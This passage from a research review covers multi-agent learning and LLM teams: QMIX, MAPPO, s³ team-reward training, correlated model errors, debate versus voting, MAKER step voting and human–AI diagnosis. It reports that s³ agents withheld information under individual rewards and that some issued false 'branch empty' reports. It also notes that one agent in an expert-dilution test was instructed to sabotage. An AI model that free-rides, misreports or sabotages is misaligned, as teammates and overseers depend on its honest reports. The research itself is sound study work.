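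The climbing game breaks the condition. When agent 2 plays its first action, agent 1's first action is better than its second (11 against −30), so *Q*₁ has to be higher for the first. When agent 2 plays its second action, agent 1's first is worse (−30 against 7), so *Q*₁ has to be higher for the second, and one set of values can't do both. Rashid and colleagues point out that, more generally, QMIX cannot perfectly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

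MAPPO, a simpler method from Chao Yu and colleagues (2021), applies proximal policy optimization to teams. Proximal policy optimization is a standard method for training one agent, and it changes the agent's policy in small, limited steps. During training, a central critic estimates how well the team will do, using information that the separate agents lack. In tests that included StarCraft II battles, simulated football and the cooperative card game Hanabi, MAPPO often matched or beat more elaborate methods with little tuning.

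Lyu and colleagues proved that a central critic doesn't solve the climbing game, even though it can learn all nine payoffs, including the 11. When the critic's estimates are used to adjust one agent's policy, the training still averages over whatever the partner currently does, so the expected change is the same as with a separate critic for each agent. Their learners with a central critic also ended at 5. They also warn that a critic given the true state of the world may mislead agents that will have to act without that information. For example, if the critic already has the location of an exit, it may give an agent too little credit for looking for it. They tested the types of critic on a wide range of common benchmarks and found no significant difference on most tasks, partly because the agents can observe almost everything in many of them.

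### s³: one reward for a team of language models

The StarCraft agents chose among game moves, but a language model can also write to its teammates, so training could in principle teach it what to tell them and when. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tried this with teams of copies of one model. The teams had no leader, special roles or speaking order. Each model had its own history, its own copy of the task and an allowance of roughly 8,000 tokens (word fragments).

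Any agent could message one teammate or all of them at any time. Each recipient got a notice and decided whether to read the message. Agents couldn't see one another's reasoning, so messages were their only way to share anything. They worked simultaneously, and the system generated their text in short pieces so that one long answer wouldn't delay the others. Teammates received random names for each problem, which kept the model from learning habits such as always deferring to agent 1.

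Training repeated the following steps 200 times:

1. For each problem in a batch, eight separate teams of four attempted it.
2. Each team received one reward, which was 0 if nobody reached the right answer. If anyone did, the reward was 1 − 0.25 × (tokens used ÷ tokens allowed).
3. The training program compared each team's reward *R* with those of all eight teams on that problem. The team's advantage was *A* = (*R* − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
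4. It assigned that advantage to every token that any member of the team had written, including reasoning and messages, and adjusted the model to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

A team that succeeds with 40 percent of its allowance earns 0.9. If two of the eight teams do so and the other six fail, the mean reward is 0.225, and the advantages are about +1.7 for each successful team and −0.6 for each failed one. This is an imprecise way to give credit, since a useless message in a successful team gets the same +1.7 as the message that solved the problem. But useless messages also appear in failed teams, so their effects tend to cancel over many comparisons.

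The reward depends on the team's best result, not on the sum or average of its members' results. A sum would let a larger team earn more just by being larger, and an average would encourage agents to solve the whole problem separately and then argue until they agreed.

#### Pooling private information

In one of the two tasks, each agent received a number from 1 to 99, written in words, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all the numbers in ascending order. Sorting four numbers is easy, so nearly all the difficulty is in exchanging them. Teams using a small model, with about 600 million parameters, solved 1.6 percent of the test problems before training and 93 percent afterwards. A version trained to imitate successful teams reached 35 percent with the same amount of practice.

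Early in training, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. Then agents began to broadcast their numbers to everyone, at first repeatedly, and by the end about 80 percent of teams had settled on exactly one broadcast per agent. Agents also learned to send their own number before reading anyone else's. They had some help from the prompt, which explained the task and included a sample broadcast of the number forty-two. When agents in the various versions misstated their own number, they gave forty-two a quarter of the time.

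When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own correct answer, success fell to 13 percent. Sending a number helps only the teammates who receive it, so the sender gained nothing under this reward. In the last 50 updates, agents that never sent a message were right slightly more often than those that did (5.6 percent versus 1.8 percent), but having a silent member lowered a team's success by about six percentage points. Economists call this conflict between individual and group interests a public goods problem. The silence apparently required no conscious plan, since the silent agents' written reasoning mentioned reward or credit in only about 1 percent of turns.

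Larger teams made the exchange harder. Let *q* be the probability that one agent's number reaches another correctly, which requires sending, reading and recording it. If transfers succeed or fail independently, a given collector in a team of *N* hears from everyone with probability *q*ᴺ⁻¹. An independent search works the other way, because one success is enough. If each agent finds the answer with probability *p*, at least one of them does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *q* = 0.9 and, for illustration, *p* = 0.3, the results are:

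| Team size | A given collector hears from everyone | At least one independent searcher succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.997 |

Each transfer would have to succeed about 98 percent of the time to keep the collector's chance at 0.73 in a team of sixteen. The team has better odds than any one collector, because every member can collect the numbers and submit an answer. That helps if one agent misreads a message, but if a member never sends its number, every collector is missing it.

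Jha and colleagues tested the trained model in larger teams without retraining it. With eight agents, it solved about 55 percent of problems, compared with about 2 percent for the version trained by imitation. Its lead fell to about 18 percentage points with twelve agents, and all the methods did poorly with sixteen. If every agent broadcasts once, a team of four handles 12 message deliveries and a team of sixteen handles 240, while each agent's allowance stays the same. Even in teams of four, agents made copying errors. In most of the failures late in training, an agent had received all the numbers but submitted a list with a wrong one in it.

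#### Searching a maze together

The other task was a search that any one agent could complete. Each agent moved through its own copy of the same maze, which had 391 rooms, three onward doors at each junction and an exit at one of 27 dead ends. Searching the whole maze could take up to 780 moves, usually more than one agent was allowed. For comparison, Jha and colleagues trained solo agents with the same budget for best-of-*N*, in which *N* agents work without communicating and only the best result counts. In each version below, the agents had first learned from demonstrations how to explore.

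| Four agents in the maze | Success |
|---|---|
| Messages, team reward (s³) | 90% |
| Messages, individual rewards | 91% |
| Best of four solo-trained agents | 80% |
| Team reward, no messages | 70% |

Copies of one model tend to have the same habits, which is a disadvantage in a search. Teams trained without demonstrations took the first door listed on 99.9 percent of their first moves. Teams with demonstrations but no messages still did much worse when the exit was behind the third door. Agents that could exchange messages could claim different branches and report the ones they had finished. They succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was, and the overlap between the rooms they visited was almost half as large.

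Individual rewards did no harm in the maze. An agent could reach the exit by itself, and reports from teammates improved its chances.

With four agents, the advantage over best-of-*N* was nine percentage points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The seven-point advantage with six agents was significant. With eight or more agents, independent searchers found the exit so often that messages made little difference to success.

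The maze is also weaker evidence than the number task that teams can invent their own organisation. In the demonstrations, scripted explorers announced which branch they would take and reported branches they had exhausted, and the trained agents kept using those two kinds of message. Reinforcement learning then raised success from 85 to 90 percent. Without demonstrations, four-agent teams reached only 14 percent, about the same as four independent agents also trained without them. The training seems to have refined a convention that the researchers supplied, whereas the agents in the number task started with only a prompt and an example.

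Agents sometimes declared a whole branch empty after seeing half of it or less, and 13 percent of these reports were false because the branch contained the exit. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for other teams. In Lesser's speech-understanding network, one node's wrong guess similarly distracted nodes with better data. Jha and colleagues suggest training agents to judge whether a teammate's report is justified. Their results come from two artificial tasks, small models and a single training run for each version, so further runs could change some of the comparisons.

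### One trainer for many agents

The agents in these systems act separately, but a central process trains them. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper on QMIX, compares the mixing network to a manager that coordinates learning. In s³, the training program collects the work of every team, updates a single set of model weights and sends the new weights to all the copies. Avalon-M1, another 2026 project that Jha and colleagues discuss, is more hierarchical, with a "CEO" agent that hires up to eight specialists, but it also trains one model with one collective reward.

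Whoever trains the agents also chooses the reward, and in the number task this choice determined whether agents shared information or kept it to themselves. A company that trains its models to work with peers, as OpenAI does, has the same influence over how they cooperate, even if the models can message each other freely afterwards.

Agents can also train separately. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists this as its own category, decentralized training with decentralized execution. Each agent learns while its partners are also changing, so an action that worked last week may fail once a partner has adjusted. Rashid and colleagues note that the most common method of this kind isn't generally guaranteed to settle, although it often performs surprisingly well. Claus and Boutilier proved that their learners would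 settle in simple repeated games, but possibly on a worse result, like the 7 in the climbing game. If fifty hospitals each trained their own agents and didn't pool their records, no central program could compare the combinations of actions and find the equivalent of the 11.

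## When does pooling several judgments give a better decision?

Agents that learned separately may still have to settle on one answer. If five hospitals each have an agent read the same scan and the agents disagree, the simplest way to reach a decision is a vote. Whether the vote beats a single agent depends on how accurate the agents are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

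The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the favourable case in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an odd number of judges, *n*, vote on it. Each judge picks the right answer with probability *p*, and the judges err independently, so learning that one is wrong gives no hint about the others. The probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

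where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in these cases:

- Exactly three judges are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, or about 84%. Adding judges pushes this figure towards 100% if *p* is above one half and towards 0% if *p* is below it. For example, if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

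Now suppose that on half the questions, picked at random, four of the judges copy the fifth. On those questions the panel is no better than one judge, so overall it is right 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.837 = 77% of the time. A larger panel helps only with the other half of the questions, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 85%.

| Judges | Always independent | All copy one judge half the time |
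|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% |

Each judge is still right 70% of the time, so testing the judges one by one would not reveal the copying. A researcher has to compare their mistakes. A common summary is the effective number of judges,

*n*ₑff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the copying example *ρ* is 0.5, so five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel is worth more than 1/*ρ* = 2. Strictly, the formula describes how much the average of the votes varies by chance. It doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, which also depends on how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

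### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models from one leaderboard on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

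Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this, since two models that both gave the true answer would appear to share an error if the key was wrong. But later studies with other tasks and other ways of setting the key also found strong correlations between models' errors.

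Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was right roughly two-thirds of the time, and a majority vote of nine independent judges of that quality should have reached about 94% accuracy. The panel reached 72.0%, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

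Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same task are worth between four and six independent judges. That comparison favours people somewhat, because any mistake most of them shared would have gone into the answer key as correct.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked small open-weight models and six frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) which of two responses was better. The frontier models were three of Google's Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026) includes a similar measurement for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked e-commerce labels. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives the correlation between small models on numerical estimates that called for a rough calculation.

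| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges built from five small open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

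The numerical study also separates two sources of error. When one model answers the same question many times, its answers scatter almost independently around their own average, so averaging them removes the scatter. If that average is too high or too low, averaging doesn't correct it, and different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

Using models from different companies does not reliably make their errors less similar. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family made much more similar errors than judges from different families (0.53 against 0.34). Kohli found only a small difference, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, models from different providers were about as correlated as Google's models were with one another.

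Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. A frontier judge and a small open-weight judge had an error correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to a panel of six frontier judges doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a majority vote of just three of the frontier judges reached 93.3%, because the small models made many more errors. On a second set of questions, where the frontier models were hardly better than the small ones, the mixed panel scored highest.

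Shared errors matter outside voting too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had picked at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With the models, about 20% received none. Some of that overlap is legitimate, since 20 perfect judges would all reject the same weak applicants. Still, the simulation suggests that decisions made by many different owners may not be independent.

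### Voting and debate

In majority voting, several agents answer the same question without seeing each other's work, and the most common answer wins. Multi-agent debate also starts with independent answers, but each agent then reads the others' answers, usually with their reasons, and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the agents vote. In some versions each agent sees all the other answers, in others it sees only a few, and in others a central agent collects the answers and writes the revision.

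The hope is that an agent with a good argument will persuade the rest. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate on its own should not be expected to make the agents more accurate. Their mathematical model works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. Each agent has an urn with, say, six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. It draws a ball, gives that answer and puts the ball back, so it is right 60% of the time.
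2. Each agent then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball to its urn for each.
3. On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn goes from 6 right balls out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60%.

If all five agents happen to answer correctly in this round, each urn rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If only one does, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%. Weighted by their probabilities, the gains and losses cancel exactly in this round and every later one, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

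Debate can make the final vote less accurate. In this example, a vote before any debate is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, it is right 67.5% of the time, because every agent's urn now reflects the same five answers and the agents are less independent.

The proof assumes that agents give a right answer with a clear explanation exactly as much weight as a wrong answer with a muddled one. It also assumes that the agents each agent listens to are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. If agents can recognise a sound argument, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones and debate should help. The theorem therefore shows the limits of debate only for agents that lack this ability, and experiments have to measure how much of it agents have.

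Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, which included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They repeated the tests with a second model.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
| Vote of five agents, no debate | 77% | 72% |
| Best version of debate | 74% | 70% |
| Two rounds of debate through a central agent | 66% | 61% |

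Arithmetic had a large effect on these averages. On that task, voting with the Qwen model was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% after two rounds of open debate and 67% after three. Without arithmetic, voting and two-round open debate tie at about 73% for that model. Debate did slightly better on some of the medical and common-sense questions. Choi and colleagues describe the average agent's accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, but on some tasks it drifted downwards, which their theory does not predict. In those cases, debate seems to have led some agents to abandon right answers.

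They also stopped any agent that had reached the right answer from changing it, which raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. This method requires already knowing the answers. A realistic substitute, in which agents usually kept or adopted the majority's answer, raised the Qwen model's average in two-round debate from 73% to 76%, still no better than a vote with no debate.

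The main tests used small models, though a version with 32 billion parameters gave similar results on two of the tasks. The agents also had no way to test an answer. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) suggest that this explains such negative results. They found that teams of agents that could build on each other's tested results often did much better than separate agents.

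### How teams average away their expert

Voting gives every judge equal weight, which works poorly when one knows far more than the rest. Discussion could fix this if the others identified the expert and deferred to them. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four language models that discussed a problem for four rounds, without assigned roles, and then voted.

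One of the tasks Pappu and colleagues gave to teams of agents came from research on human groups. The team imagines it has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their value for survival. NASA's ranking is the answer key, and one agent was given the experts' reasoning. When the team didn't know which agent had it, the team's ranking errors were 79% larger than the informed agent's alone. Telling the team who the expert was made no real difference, as its errors were then 82% larger. In earlier studies, human groups generally performed as well as their expert once they knew who it was.

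The transcripts suggest why. Teams did worse when non-experts proposed compromises or the expert conceded, and better when the others deferred to the expert. In one conversation, the expert explained that the portable heating unit should not move up the list because spacesuits have their own temperature control. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed 8th place as a compromise.

A little arithmetic shows why larger teams would suffer more. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place, the expert puts it there and everyone else puts it 5th. If the team settles on the average, the result is:

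| Team size | Average place | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9th | 4 |
| 4 | 7th | 6 |
| 8 | 6th | 7 |

Pappu and colleagues tested teams of several sizes and found that larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three human-group tasks. Averaging members' opinions dilutes the expert's, but it also offers some protection against a bad member. When one agent was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, the result hardly changed, probably because the others averaged away its opinion too.

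These tasks used older, inexpensive models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini). Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models on five standard benchmarks, where different members were best at different questions. The largest losses they report, from 6% to 41%, compare a team with an imaginary one that always picks a member who has the right answer, if anyone does. Comparing the teams with their best single member gives a milder picture:

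| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% |

Without help, the teams fell slightly short of their best member on four benchmarks and well short on mathematics. When told which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat their best member on four of the five. So the models made some use of expertise once they knew who had it. But a real team would rarely have that information for every question. Each benchmark also had only 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

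### Talking too soon

The timing of communication between agents may matter as much as its content. Hutchins explored this in chapter 5 of *Cognition in the Wild*, starting from a 1978 collision in Chesapeake Bay. The captain of a Coast Guard cutter saw the lights of an approaching ship and mistook it for a fishing boat travelling in the same direction as the cutter. When the gap closed quickly, he concluded that the boat must be very slow. The first mate had read the lights correctly but assumed that the captain had too, and said nothing. The captain then turned across the other ship's path.

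More communication would probably have helped that night. Hutchins used a computer simulation to test whether it helps in general. Each simulated person was a small network of hypotheses. Compatible hypotheses strengthened each other and conflicting ones weakened each other, so the network gradually settled on one consistent reading of events. Once it had settled, contrary evidence had little effect. The captain's mistake followed the same pattern, since he took each new observation as evidence that he was seeing a fishing boat.

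Hutchins then connected several networks so that support for a hypothesis in one raised support for it in the others. He varied which networks were connected, how strongly, and how early they began communicating. When the connections were strong from the start, a slight early lead for one hypothesis spread through the group before each network had processed its own evidence. The networks could then all settle on a hypothesis that fitted their combined evidence poorly. Such a group was even less likely to move away from its initial hypothesis than its members would have been alone.

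When the networks began without communicating, they often settled on different readings. This gave the group more than one reading to consider, but it still needed a way to choose among them. Delaying communication also had a drawback, because a network's reading was hard to change once it had settled.

The simulation is too simple to show how many minutes a team should work in silence. But it points to the same precaution as the urn model, which is to record each agent's own answer before it reads anyone else's. Similarly, the cutter Hutchins describes needed a first mate who formed his own view of the lights and reported it.

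### Voting on every step: MAKER

A vote at the end of a long task comes too late to catch a mistake made near the beginning. If an agent is right 99% of the time at each step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and practically no chance of completing a million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system called MAKER, which holds a separate vote on every step.

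Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. An agent receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle. It proposes the next move and describes the resulting position.
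2. The system throws out any reply that is too long or has the wrong format, since these often indicate a confused agent.
3. Other agents answer the same question independently until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning answer becomes the starting point for the next step.

To see how reliable this is, suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and every wrong vote names the same wrong move, which is the hardest case for the system. Take any series of votes that ends with the right move *k* ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes turns it into a series that ends with the wrong move *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones and the swapped series has the reverse, so the original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely. The ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the vote picks the right move. Over *s* steps, the chance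 of making no mistake at all is

*P* = [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

With *p* = 0.99, the odds in favour of the right move are 99ᵏ to 1:

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected errors in the whole puzzle | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
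| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a mistake about 99 times less likely, so a task can be about 99 times longer with the same reliability. The total number of votes needed therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the task with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model that was wrong on about one step in a thousand. They required a lead of three votes, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

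The calculation assumes that every step is equally easy, but a few steps were much harder than the rest. One needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Without the filter for long or badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than they would have been if errors were independent. If a model chooses the wrong move in some position more than half the time, voting makes a wrong choice more likely. With a probability *p* = 0.4 of choosing correctly and a required lead of three votes, the system would choose the wrong move 77% of the time, compared with 60% for a single agent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question or using different models, but the earlier measurements suggest that changing models may not always be enough.

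Few real tasks split into steps as neatly as this puzzle. The designers knew every step in advance and supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. Each position fits in a short message, and each move has one right answer that a program can compare letter by letter. For the shop whose website keeps losing orders, most of the work is finding the steps. Ten agents might propose ten sensible repairs in different words, so counting their votes would first require judging which proposals amount to the same repair. An early choice can also look right to every voter and prove wrong only when someone learns more about the fault.

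Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that how many important problems can be divided in this way remains an open question. They have begun testing a version in which agents also propose and vote on the divisions, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, which is still a task with exact answers. They also point out that a few lines of ordinary code could have solved the Towers of Hanoi. The run is good evidence that voting can control random slips in execution, but it didn't test whether a group can work out what to do.

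### People and models together

If models share so many errors, they may gain more from being pooled with people than with other models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) tested this with 2,133 written medical cases and more than 40,000 diagnoses from physicians on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. Each physician and model ranked possible diagnoses without discussion, and a program combined the rankings.

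The program gave a diagnosis full credit for first place on a list, half for second, a third for third and so on. It then multiplied this credit by a weight based on past accuracy, with a separate weight for each model and one shared by all physicians. Suppose a model with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a physician with a weight of 0.6 lists the clot first. Pneumonia scores 1, but the clot scores 0.5 from the model plus 0.6 from the physician, for a total of 1.1. The clot therefore ranks first, even though the model is more reliable and ranked it second.

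Four of the five models did better than the average physician, yet adding a single physician improved every model. Adding physicians also improved the five models' combined list, because people and models tended to miss different cases. The models' lists left out the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had it in roughly a third of those. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely than two models to name the same wrong disease, so combining their answers reinforced right diagnoses more than wrong ones.

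A broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found less encouraging results across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was small but statistically clear, at 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in tasks where participants chose between fixed options. When the task was to create text or images, the combination did better on average than either alone, but there were too few such results to be confident.

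The outcome also depended on which partner was stronger. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, participants used AI advice of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds may also have been good at noticing when the AI was wrong. People judging hotel reviews too often overruled the AI when it was right.

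Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from the procedure. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Zöller and colleagues collected independent answers and let a formula combine them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that gains are well documented when researchers pool independent judgments statistically. (Several of them also worked on the diagnosis study.)

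Berger and colleagues also reexamined the 74 papers in the review and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned whether their answers were right. Without such feedback, a person can't easily find out when to trust the AI. Results were somewhat better with feedback, particularly when the AI also explained its answers, but the estimates were uncertain and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. The lack of feedback is therefore a plausible but undemonstrated explanation for part of the shortfall.

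Sharing the final decision between a person and a model is harder when the model is stronger. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A later trial with 70 clinicians, reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, used a more careful procedure in which the clinician and the model each made a diagnosis, and the model then set out where they agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% this way, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The model alone scored 90%, but the difference from the joint results was not statistically significant.

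A physician who is right less often than the model can still improve the decision if their errors are independent and each judgment is weighted sensibly. In a yes-or-no diagnosis with no prior reason to favour either answer, a model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, and a physician who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Independent odds multiply, so one physician should never overrule the model, two who both disagree with it exactly balance it (3 × 3 = 9), and three outweigh it (27 to 9). Following the model unless all three physicians disagree with it would be right about 93% of the time, three percentage points better than the model alone. The calculation no longer holds if the physicians read the model's answer before giving their own.

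## When does a team of agents do better than agents working alone?

Voting suits questions that each agent can answer by itself. On a longer job, an agent searches, runs something, looks at the result and decides what to try next, perhaps hundreds of times. Whether a team helps with such work depends partly on what it is compared with. Four agents may beat one just because they get four tries. A fair experiment therefore either gives a single agent the whole team's computing budget or compares the team with best-of-*N*, the best result from the same number of agents working separately. Two large sets of experiments each use one of these comparisons, and their results seem at first to disagree.

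### Five ways to organise the same work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same budget. (This is a different Kim from the one who measured correlated errors.) They compared one agent with four kinds of team, each with three workers:

| Arrangement | What passes between agents | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
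| Single | Nothing, since one agent keeps the whole history in one memory | The agent |
| Independent | Nothing between workers, but each sends its result to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the results together without comparing them or taking a vote |
| Centralized | An orchestrator sends out subtasks and receives findings, for up to five rounds | The orchestrator |
| Decentralized | Every worker exchanges messages with every other, in three rounds of debate | Agreement among the workers |
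| Hybrid | The same as centralized, plus some messages between workers | The orchestrator |

The independent team has no step that picks the best result, so it is not best-of-*N*. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well separate agents would do with a good way of choosing among their answers.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four benchmarks. They later added two more benchmarks, which they ran on only eight models because Anthropic had retired one. In total, they tested 260 configurations (9 × 5 × 4 + 8 × 5 × 2). They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout, and each trial used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning on average, whether it involved one agent or several.

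Equal token budgets are fair, but they put teams at a disadvantage because teams divide the budget over more turns. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team about 44, so if each uses 4,800 tokens, the single agent has roughly 670 per turn and the hybrid team 110.

### From +81% to −70%

The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralized |
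|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across web pages) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench (jobs at a command line) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| WorkBench (email, calendars and other office work) | 63% | 56% | 62% |

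In relative terms, the centralized team gained 80.8% on financial analysis, and the independent team lost 70% on planning. The decentralized team did best on web search, scoring 35%, and on office work, scoring 66%. The hybrid team lost least on planning, but its score fell to 35%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but almost none of the individual changes were close to that. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each for the repair and command-line benchmarks, so small differences on those two mean little.

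The records of individual runs suggest why the results for finance and planning differed so much. A question about a merger needs news about regulators, company filings and an assessment of how the business will change. Three agents can research these at the same time and an orchestrator can combine their findings, whereas a single agent tended to go through the sources one by one without examining any in depth. One planning task, making a diorite wall in Minecraft, takes three steps: looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting. The centralized team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory (which everyone could already see) and a third the crafting. Two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and the team used its tokens discussing them.

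Unlike the planning tasks, the finance questions split into parts that don't depend on one another. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because the two benchmarks score almost the same on the researchers' complexity scale from 0 to 1 (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for planning).

### Does a good single agent make a team pointless?

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. Leaving out the other terms, it has the form

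success = … + 0.040 × *A* − 0.236 × *A* × *S*,

where *A* rises with the number of agents and *S* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. Adding agents helps as long as 0.040 − 0.236 × *S* is positive, so the break-even point is *S* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17. Converted back into a success rate, that is about 45%.

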